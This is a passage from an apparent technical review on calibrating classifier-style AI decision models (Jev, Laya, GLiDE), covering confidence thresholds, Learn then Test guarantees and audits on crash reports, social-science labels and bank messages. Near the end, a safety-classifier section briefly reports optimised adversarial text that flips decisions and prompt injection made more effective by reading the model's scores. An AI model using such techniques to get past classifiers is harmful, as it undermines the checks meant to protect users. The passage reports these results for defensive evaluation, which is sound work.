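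CORA takes 256 training questions at a time, sorts the model's answers into ten bins by confidence, and moves each confidence towards the accuracy of its bin. It doesn't use a proper scoring rule. If 15 of 20 answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right, the target for all 20 is 0.75, including the five wrong ones. This target rewards calibration but doesn't reward separating right answers from wrong ones within a bin. Wang and colleagues ran each recipe only once, so the small differences between CtR and CORA are weak evidence that either is better. On text, neither gave a clear improvement. CORA's ECE was 0.055, compared with 0.057 at the start, and CtR's log loss was slightly worse.

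The earlier training on labelled questions had raised accuracy on images, videos and text, but had improved calibration only on text. On images, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 83.3%, while the ECE barely changed, from 0.058 to 0.060. On videos, accuracy rose by nearly eight points, but the ECE got worse, from 0.050 to 0.077.

In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) trained a family of typed decision models that reached a low ECE without a fitted temperature. Their training combined the log loss on the labelled answer with a penalty for departing from the probabilities of "teacher" models. One teacher could reason in writing before answering. When its confidence without reasoning was below 0.8, the target was the average of its probabilities with and without reasoning. If the target is 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is lowest when the model gives those probabilities, whereas the log loss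 on a single label keeps falling as the probability of the labelled answer approaches 1. The experiment comparing the two kinds of target measured accuracy, not calibration, so it doesn't show how much of the low ECE comes from the teachers.

On the hidden test questions of the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public ranking of such models, GLiDE V1.2 had an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.080 for Jev 1.14. Its ECE ranged from 0.018 on language tasks to 0.075 on knowledge tasks. A later version with 27 billion parameters raised the index score from 71.5 to 73.4, with almost the same ECE, 0.021. The version with 9 billion parameters scored 62.5 but had the lowest ECE of the family, 0.017. The three smallest versions had lower scores and higher ECEs, between 0.049 and 0.076.

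### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose that sending a ticket to the wrong team costs a help desk 10 units of staff time, and that referring it to a person costs 1. If the top probability $p$ is the true chance of being right, acting on the model's answer costs $10(1-p)$ on average. Acting is cheaper than referring when

$$10(1-p)<1,\quad\text{that is, when }p>0.9$$

If an error costs $C_e$ and a referral costs $C_r$, the software should act when the answer's probability exceeds $1-C_r/C_e$. Taken at face value, the payout ticket's probability of 0.97 gives acting an expected cost of 0.3, so the software should act. If labelled tickets show that the model needs recalibrating with a temperature of 2, the answer is still A, but its probability falls to 0.77 and the expected cost of acting rises to 2.3, so the software should refer the ticket.

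Brom tested the 0.9 threshold on 1,000 Portuguese requests to a voice assistant, with five possible intents each. Referring every request would give a loss of 1 per request. Jev was well calibrated on these requests, and the threshold reduced the loss to 0.25, close to the 0.23 from a threshold fitted to labelled examples. The multilingual version of Laya was overconfident, and the same threshold gave a loss of 0.99, almost the same as referring every request. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79. If each error counts as a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99. Laya's loss was then 3.04 before temperature scaling and 1.28 after it, both worse than referring every request. A threshold this high requires good calibration among the most confident answers, which a temperature fitted to all answers doesn't guarantee.

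The cost rule concerns answers right at the threshold, which can be much less accurate than the average of everything above it. Allahyar and colleagues report how accurate GLiDE V1.2 is above several thresholds, and subtracting neighbouring figures gives its accuracy within each range of confidence:

| Range of confidence | Share of answers in range | Accuracy in range | Accuracy in this range and all higher ones |
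|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 9.2% | 35% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 14.7% | 56% | 86.2% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 8.2% | 67% | 92.0% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 11.9% | 84% | 95.0% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Answers above a threshold of 0.8 are right 95% of the time on average, but those between 0.8 and 0.9 are right only about 84% of the time. If an error carries a loss of 10, acting on an answer in this range has an expected loss of 1.6, which is more than the loss from a referral.

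### Why observed accuracy is optimistic

A manager may prefer a promise about average accuracy, for example that at least 95% of automatically routed tickets go to the right team. The obvious method is to measure accuracy above each possible threshold on some labelled tickets and keep the lowest threshold that reaches 95%. The result is a point-estimate threshold, because the method treats the observed accuracy as the true accuracy.

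Suppose the true accuracy above some threshold is 94%. In a sample of 100 accepted tickets, 95 or more will be right 44% of the time, and the threshold will then appear to meet the target. The search also examines many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, which favours thresholds whose sample accuracy is higher than their true accuracy by chance. Brom argues that the search typically stops close to the point where the true accuracy equals the target, so accuracy on new data has about an even chance of meeting the target.

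Khan and Misri's thresholds for Laya had this problem. They aimed for an error rate of 10% and picked each threshold by observed accuracy, using separate questions for testing:

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original confidences | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, after separate temperatures | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A threshold for each group, original confidences | 45.4% | 10.3% |

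With the original confidences, a single threshold had to be extremely high to exclude the overconfident answers on long lists, so it excluded nearly all the other answers too. Separate thresholds solved this as well as recalibration did, because a temperature hardly changes the order of answers within a group. But neither method reliably met the target of an error rate at or below 10%. In ten repetitions with different splits, separate thresholds met it four times and the recalibrated confidences never did.

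### How many error-free cases are enough

A safer method asks how likely the labelled results would be if the true accuracy were no better than the target. If the true accuracy above a fixed threshold is 95%, the chance that $n$ accepted tickets are all right is $0.95^n$. This is 0.051 for 58 tickets and 0.0485 for 59. With 59 error-free tickets, a team can therefore claim an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence, meaning that a threshold with a lower true accuracy would pass this test less than 5% of the time. One error raises the requirement to 93 tickets, and a target of 99% requires 299 tickets without an error. (Brom gives 58 and 298 because his formula starts from a uniform prior, which has the effect of one extra right answer.)

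Only accepted tickets count, so if the threshold accepts 30% of tickets, the team needs about 200 labelled tickets to get 59 accepted ones. The team must also choose the threshold before looking at these labels, because the more thresholds it tries, the more likely it is that one will look good by chance.

The Learn then Test procedure can search for a threshold without this problem. It starts at the highest threshold that accepts enough labelled answers to pass and applies the same kind of test, allowing for errors. It moves to the next lower threshold after each pass and stops at the first failure. It can end on a threshold that misses the target only if it passes the first such threshold it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds it tries.

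### Brom's audit of threshold promises

In October 2026, Brom compared these methods in 190 combinations of model, data and target. The models were Jev and several versions of Laya, and the data included voice-assistant requests in many languages, news headlines, financial tweets and political claims. In each evaluation, Brom treated the available items as the whole population. He drew thousands of calibration samples from it, used each one to choose a threshold, and checked that threshold's accuracy on the population. A method violated its guarantee if its thresholds clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the samples.

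Point-estimate thresholds broke their promise in 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test in none:

| | Jev | Laya as released | Laya fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 18 | 82 | 90 |
| Promise kept, point estimate | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| Promise kept, Learn then Test | 18 | 82 | 90 |
| Samples missing the target, point estimate | 29.0% | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| Samples missing the target, Learn then Test | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
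| Automatic decisions per 1,000, point estimate | 659 | 277 | 737 |
| Automatic decisions per 1,000, Learn then Test | 478 | 89 | 652 |

The guarantee reduces the number of automatic decisions, most of all for the weakest model. Some successes also involve no automatic decisions, because a sample in which no threshold passes counts as a success. Brom also tested a Bayesian lower bound that selects the lowest passing threshold anywhere on the list. It allowed more automatic decisions than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and succeeded in 183, with six unclear results and one clear failure, but it has no formal guarantee.

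Learn then Test's guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Brom checked six thresholds on new requests from the same dataset, about 3,000 in each of two languages. In two of the six cases, even the methods with a bound failed. A fine-tuned version of Laya was 97.5% accurate on the original requests and 96.5% accurate on the new ones. That one-point drop was enough to make Learn then Test miss a 99% target in 30% of the samples. Near-duplicates of training data among the original requests may have inflated the 97.5% figure.

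A change of language did more damage. Brom set a threshold for Jev on 1,000 English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy on accepted requests, and applied it to a different 1,000 requests in each of 51 other locales. Only 8 of them met the target. In English, the threshold accepted more than 99% of requests, and 96.2% of those answers were right, 1.2 points above the target. The locales that met the target were exactly those where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, which is good calibration, but an average gap of one to three points can eliminate a 1.2-point margin.

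Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. Brom added misspellings to the requests, and in some versions also swapped words and removed accents and punctuation. Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average, but thresholds set on clean text no longer met their 95% guarantee in 9 of 12 noisy conditions. For a fine-tuned version of Laya, they failed in 11. Adding noise to half of Laya's training examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese without reducing accuracy on clean text.

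Brom also searched for the single typo that would do the most harm to each request. These typos changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. In English, "open temperature" went to the weather with probability 0.9993, but "open temprature" went to the music player. The decisions that typos changed had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typo was added.

When the models had to rate political claims on a six-level scale from the statement alone, no method found a threshold that supported even 90% accuracy. Jev was right on 45% of its 20 most confident answers. The statements may not contain enough information for a six-level rating. When Brom reduced the question to whether a claim fell on the true or false side of the scale, the 100 most confident answers were right 95% to 97% of the time.

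Brom simulated streams of requests that changed over time, either because new topics appeared or because some labels swapped meanings. With a fixed threshold, the accuracy of automatic decisions was below 95% in 94% to 96% of the 500-request windows after the change. Rerunning Learn then Test in every window reduced the share of windows below 95% accuracy to 37% for new topics and 21% for swapped labels. This required labels for 302 of every 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 of every 1,000 with swapped labels, mostly from the people who handled the referrals.

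### Sending near ties to a larger model

A referral can also go to a larger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested whether the margin between the top two letters shows which questions to pass on. They paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the same three families, and asked questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The half of the questions with the smallest margins went to the larger model. The comparison was with sending a random half:

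| Task | Accuracy gain over a random half | AUROC for finding correctable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 1.4 to 4.7 points | 0.612 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 2.5 to 5.6 points | 0.705 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | −1.0 to 1.1 points | 0.510 |

On reading comprehension, the small Qwen3 model alone had an accuracy of 48.7%, and the larger model alone had 74.5%. Passing half of the questions to the larger model gave 66.3%, whereas passing on a random half would have given about 61.6%.

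The AUROC here measures whether a small margin picks out questions that the small model gets wrong and the larger one gets right. A near tie is useful only if the larger model is more likely to answer that question correctly. On the exam questions, both models were wrong about two thirds of the time, so passing a question to the larger model often didn't help. Even on the fifth of questions with the largest margins, where the small models were most confident, their error rates were between 63% and 86%.

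A single margin threshold also passed different shares of questions to the larger model in different languages. When half of all questions were passed on, these shares differed by up to 30 percentage points, and English had the lowest share on average. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference and changed overall accuracy by less than one point in every comparison. Passing on a quarter of the questions cut the running time by 28% to 58% compared with using the larger model for everything, while passing on half cut it by 1% to 32%.

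## Audits of classifiers in use

Researchers chose the thresholds described so far, mostly using benchmark questions. Developers now build similar thresholds into ordinary software, often using Jev. In the weeks after Jev's release, separate groups checked its probabilities on police crash reports, social-science texts and bank customers' messages. Jev was mostly underconfident on the crash reports and overconfident on the other two.

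### What Jev returns

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice question picks one option from the caller's list, and a Score question places the input on a scale of ordered levels. Both return a probability for every option or level and a number called "confidence". A Noul question asks whether a statement is true and returns only the probability of yes. In one Score example from Jevals, Jev assigned a restaurant review a probability of 0.69 for level 1 ("Mixed") and 0.31 for level 2 ("Positive"). The score is the average level, 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31.

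Brom describes the confidence field as chance-corrected confidence, but an example from TypeSafe's quickstart page doesn't fit that formula. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces the example. A customer can't connect a payment account, and Jev gives technical 0.840, billing 0.159 and sales 0.001, with a confidence of 0.596. The candidate formulas give these values:

| Formula | Value |
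|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.840 |
| Chance-corrected confidence | 0.760 |
| Margin | 0.681 |
| Rescaled sum of squares | 0.596 |
| 1 minus normalised entropy | 0.594 |

The rescaled sum of squares is $(k\sum p_i^2-1)/(k-1)$ for $k$ options. It matches the example to three decimals, but the entropy formula is close enough that rounding could explain the difference. The formula may also have changed between versions, since the example gives probabilities to three decimals and the audited version returns two.

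For the probabilities 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the rescaled sum of squares is 0.16 instead of 0.40. A developer is therefore safer ignoring the field and computing a measure from the option probabilities.

### What TypeSafe claims and what it has published

Almeida's launch post explains its promise of calibrated probabilities as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination, a weaker property.

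According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's architecture, training data or training reward. It publishes no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev's answers on its own workflows with the average answer of two leading language models. Islam points out that this measures agreement with bigger models. If those models share a mistake, Jev scores better by repeating it. TypeSafe had published no calibration figures when the first audits appeared.

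Even published figures would not be enough for a particular user, because the vendor never sees the mix of inputs that its model will receive. Molas makes this argument about the law firm and the pharmacy, and it applies to any vendor, but it doesn't show how large the errors will be. Molas also cites a user's test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads. As with the fair die, an unfamiliar mix of inputs can't explain that error, because the prompt contains the true probability.

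### Police crash reports

Texas police officers write a short narrative for each crash they record. It may mention details that the form's coded fields often miss, such as a driver falling asleep or using a phone. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, had Jev answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 narratives for $30.22 in total. Three trained coders then answered some of the 16 yes/no questions for 400 narratives, which gave 2,416 usable judgements. The coders saw neither Jev's probabilities nor the official codes, and the researchers weighted the judgements to represent a random sample of 150,000 narratives.

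Jev found 91.5% of the cases where the right answer was yes, and 90.2% of its yes answers were correct. Its ECE was low, at 0.023, but its probabilities of yes averaged 4.8%, while the right answer was yes in only 2.7% of cases. Adding up the probabilities to estimate how many crashes involved each factor would therefore overcount by about 80%.

Rafe and Das fitted the same kind of line as in Platt scaling. If $p$ is Jev's probability of yes and $q$ is the fitted frequency of yes,

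$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=-0.82+1.63\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Jev's probability of yes | Fitted frequency of yes |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |

The slope of 1.63 means the probabilities are not extreme enough, and the negative intercept means they are also too high overall. Jev is therefore underconfident when its probability of yes is well above or below 0.5, but overconfident when it is slightly above 0.5. At a probability of 0.60, the fitted frequency is only 0.46.

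To test the correction, the researchers fitted the line on half of the narratives and measured the error on the other half, repeating this with different splits. The ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, a factor of 3.3. They also fitted a separate line for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 positive labels. The error fell for ten of these questions and rose slightly for the one on vehicle defects. At the coders' median speed, the labelling took each coder about 3.4 hours.

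An ordinary accuracy target is of little use for such rare events, because a program that always answered no would be right 97.3% of the time. Rafe and Das instead worked out what share of the flagged cases a person would have to read for at least 90% of the rest to be right. The share was 0.8% over all sixteen questions, but 64% for unworn seat belts, 68% for deliberate crashes and 72% for wrong-way driving. The seat belt and deliberate crash figures are each based on only five positive labels.

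Two leading language models received the same narratives and instructions, and stated their confidence as text. One was more accurate than Jev and the other about equally accurate. One was also calibrated without correction, so in this test Jev's native probabilities had no general advantage over stated confidence.

### Social-science texts and bank messages

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev on 7,977 texts across 18 labelling tasks and compared it with 19 language models that stated their confidence. They registered their hypotheses in advance and set aside three tasks as a pilot. On the other 15, Jev's median ECE was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the language models but well above the best model's 0.066. They had hypothesized that answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would be at least 85% accurate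 on the median task, but these answers, which made up 37.6% of the total, were 81.5% accurate.

Jev's confidence was almost useless on one task, which the median does not show. Its ECE was 0.538 when it rated the empathy shown in peer-support conversations. Even its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only 38.3% of the time, barely above the 37.1% base rate.

All 19 language models, like Jev, scored below random guessing on empathy by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight. An older model trained on the task's own examples had scored 71.6 out of 100, compared with 26.9 for Jev, so the labels do follow a pattern. The language models probably scored poorly because the labels follow a convention that the prompt doesn't convey. Jev's confidence did not indicate this problem, and only labelled examples would have revealed it.

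On another task, naming features of Indian English dialect, Jev had the highest accuracy score and the lowest ECE (0.063) of all the models tested. A researcher who had checked Jev only on dialect would have had good reason to trust its confidence, but that confidence was badly misleading on the empathy task.

Islam tested Jev on 1,232 messages from Banking77, each with 77 possible intents. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, close to the 79.7% that Deußer and colleagues found, but its average confidence was 88.1%. The two ends of that average behaved differently:

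| Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (41% of answers) | 97.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 44% |

A program that accepted only answers with a probability of 1.0 would do well, but one that treated 0.65 as "probably right" would be wrong more often than right. Fitting a temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. More labels could hardly help, partly because no temperature can change the probability of answers already at 1.0.

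### Why the errors point in different directions

The crash audit consisted mostly of easy negatives. A typical narrative doesn't mention a pregnancy or a phone, and Jev was underconfident in "no" because it gave "yes" a probability of a few hundredths when the true frequency was close to zero. In Banking77, each message has to be assigned to one of 77 intents, many of them similar. Jev was wrong about a fifth of the time, which left far more room for overconfidence.

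The labels also differed. The crash coders judged only what the narrative stated, and Rafe and Das dropped cases that the coders disputed or found unclear. Social-science benchmarks give each text one label, even for concepts on which trained annotators disagree. Such labels, like wrong ones, can make a confident model look overconfident.

The type of question may matter too. The crash figures come from Noul questions, while the other two tests used Choice. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which asking a separate Noul question about each option, then renormalising, gave much better calibration than one Choice question. Molas cites another with a similar result. Question type and subject matter changed together in these audits, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

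Even within one kind of work, a model can overestimate or underestimate the probability of yes depending on the base rate, the share of cases where yes is the right answer. Tang and Zheng report on a study that used Jev to detect alignment failures, cases where an AI system acts against what its developers or users intended. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168, because Jev's average probability did not match each benchmark's base rate. Pooling hides such errors when they are in opposite directions, as with Laya's short and long lists. The single-benchmark figure is the relevant one for users, who work with one base rate at a time.

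Open typed decision models show the same dependence on the data. Duan and colleagues tested several on 200 questions each from BBQ, which probes for social stereotypes, and from a collection of opinion-survey questions:

| Model | ECE, BBQ | ECE, opinion surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.393 | 0.114 |
| lightjev | 0.239 | 0.043 |
| jevforge-0.8b | 0.111 | 0.276 |
| nimble-9b | 0.104 | 0.186 |

On BBQ, jevforge's calibration error is less than half of lightjev's, but on the surveys it is more than six times as large. A developer who used only one of these results to pick the better-calibrated model would pick the worse one for the other kind of question. On the surveys, lightjev's low calibration error means that its probabilities were close to its actual accuracy, but that accuracy was only 35.5%.

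### Rounding, zeros and repeated requests

Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01. Rafe and Das found this in the data; the documentation doesn't mention it. For near ties, the rounding error can be as large as the lead. When Jev returned 0.50 for ask and 0.49 for block, the unrounded gap could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

Rounding is most harmful when events are rare. The smallest value that Rafe and Das saw for a yes/no question was 0.01, so the average probability cannot fall below 1%. Counting narratives with probabilities above 0.5 gives an estimate that about 0.12% of the sample mentions a pregnancy. The average probability was 1.18%, about ten times as high, and four fifths of it came from narratives at the 0.01 minimum. If the true share $\rho$ is below 0.01, the ECE must be at least $0.01-\rho$, however well the model ranks the cases. Recalibration can fix this by mapping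 0.01 to a smaller value.

Reports conflict on whether Jev ever returns a probability of exactly 0. Rafe and Das found no zero in 2.4 million answers, and Tang and Zheng repeat this as a general property of Jev. But Islam found that Jev gave the correct intent exactly 0 in 6.2% of messages, and most of the answers in Brom's data have 0.00 on every option but one.

The question type explains the conflict. Sixteen yes/no questions about 150,000 narratives make 2.4 million answers, so the minimum of 0.01 evidently applies to Noul. It can't apply to Choice, which allows up to 255 options, because with that many options the probabilities would add up to more than 1. With 77 options, a minimum of 0.01 would limit the top probability to 0.24, yet 41% of Islam's answers had a confidence of 1.0. The zeros in Choice answers are presumably small probabilities that Jev rounds down.

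They still matter for a program that falls back on the second or third option. The 6.2% amounts to about 76 messages, or roughly 30% of Jev's errors in the test. In those cases, neither lowering the threshold nor adjusting the temperature can recover the right answer.

A classifier can give different answers to identical requests. In a test on contracts that Tang and Zheng describe, 4 of 510 labels (0.8%) changed when the researchers repeated the run, which is consistent with the maximum of 1.3% that Sun and colleagues measured. A shift of 0.01 is enough to change the argmax choice in a near tie, so a program that must treat equal cases equally should send near ties to a person or a fixed rule.

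A new version of the model could cause larger changes. In Tang and Zheng's review, every study of Jev that names a version used 1.13, so these studies don't show whether a threshold still works after an update. Rafe and Das requested a fixed version and recorded the version identifier returned with every call, which would reveal whether the model had been replaced without notice.

### The first 28 papers

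Tang and Zheng read every paper on typed decision models that they could find from 19 to 24 September 2026. Of the 28 papers, 22 evaluated Jev, five built open or alternative models, and one surveyed public software projects. Their main finding is that the typed interface had shown no accuracy advantage of its own over an ordinary readout of label probabilities.

Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 included no label-probability baseline. In any of these 21 that compared Jev with language models, the language models wrote their answers as text. A difference in such a comparison could come from the model, its training or the readout, so the effect of the readout can't be isolated.

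Five papers included the baseline. Yu and Yao trained an open vision model twice with the same data and training budget, once with a dedicated output for typed answers and once with the usual letter readout. Accuracy was 0.761 both times. Ren and colleagues built a scam-call detector from the open model Qwen3-4B. The AUROC was 0.972 with a typed readout and 0.950 when they read label probabilities from a version trained to write its answer. The difference was not statistically significant even when they combined three training runs, and the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.050 for both. For PixelJev, an open model that answers questions about images, reading the option letters gave the same answer as ordinary text generation whenever the generated text was valid. In Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison, the open decision system with the highest median accuracy score was an untrained model with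 4 billion parameters, read through its option letters.

These tests used open models. Nobody outside TypeSafe can read letters from Jev's weights, so the finding doesn't show whether Jev's training gives it an advantage. On this evidence, a developer with an open model has no reason to expect that replacing the letter readout with a typed one will improve accuracy.

Some claims that Jev equals larger models also rest on very easy tests. In one, Jev and the models compared with it all got 63 of 63 contract checks right. Jev scored lower on harder tests, by a median of 11.6 points on Ibrahim and Zaki's 15 main tasks and by 14.6 points on a test of judging other models' answers.

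The clear benefits were speed and lower cost. Programs in several of the studies kept Jev's confident answers and sent the rest to a larger model. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, this matched the larger model at 27% to 56% of its cost. The method fails when both models make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev to grade texts against written criteria and examined its most confident errors. Larger models repeated the wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, so sending them on would have cost more and corrected almost none of the errors.

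### Safety classifiers

Llama Guard, a family of open models from Meta, checks whether a message to or from a chat assistant is harmful. It first writes "safe" or "unsafe", then gives the kind of harm if the message is unsafe. Software can therefore read the probability of "unsafe" at the answer position, as it would for an answer letter, and block the message if that probability exceeds a threshold.

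Harmful messages are usually much rarer in use than in a test set. Suppose a safety classifier is calibrated on a test set where half of the messages are unsafe, and a company uses it where 1% are. If the harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same as before, the odds of "unsafe" shrink by a factor of 99:

| Probability of "unsafe" | Chance of being unsafe, test set | Chance of being unsafe, in use |
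|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 91% |

A company that blocked everything above 0.90 would block many harmless messages. Two decimal places are also too few, because 0.99 and 0.999 lead to very different decisions, and 0.999 would round to 1.00.

People may also write messages to mislead the classifier. Tang and Zheng describe Xu's experiments, which added text to Jev's input without changing the right answer. A neutral addition changed 2.2% of the answers that had been right, little more than repetition alone does. A single addition aimed at a particular wrong answer changed 16.9%, and additions chosen by optimisation changed 61.4%. After optimisation, 45% of the originally correct decisions had a probability of at least 0.7 on a wrong option, so a confidence threshold would have accepted many of these errors.

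Access to the probabilities can also help an attacker. In Wu and Lim's tests of prompt injection, where the input contains hidden instructions to the model, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, and 3.5% of the time when the attacker used Jev's scores to improve the wording. The higher rate is still low, but it is a reason not to show the scores to people who would gain from changing them.

### Access to token probabilities

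A letter readout requires an interface that returns token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki accessed 19 language models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and got usable token probabilities from none of the models. These included GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini models, as well as open models such as Llama and Qwen. For the open models, the limit comes from the hosting service, because anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can read every logit.

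Some hosts of open models document access to log probabilities. Scaleway's reference for its chat interface, for example, lists them for each token of the reply. If these cover only the token the model chose, an auditor can still confirm a decisive answer. When A has a raw probability of 0.776, no other letter can have more than 0.224. But when A has 0.216, the letters could be nearly tied, or A could be well ahead of letters that have almost no probability.

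Cloudflare's *qwen3 30b a3b fp8*, the reference page for an open Qwen model, lists log probabilities for the prompt instead. A developer could add each letter to the prompt in turn and read the probability of that last token. For the payout ticket, the four requests would return 0.776, 0.008, 0.008 and 0.008, which add up to an answer mass of 0.80. Jev's interface can't provide the answer mass because it returns only probabilities that already add up to 1.

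Other interfaces return only a short list of the most probable tokens. With five tokens and twenty options, at least fifteen options are missing. The error is limited because no missing letter can be more probable than the last token on the list. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.001, fifteen missing letters have a total probability of at most 0.015. If it has a probability of 0.04, their total could be as high as 0.60, or whatever the listed tokens leave over if that is less, and the renormalised probability of the top letter could be far too high.
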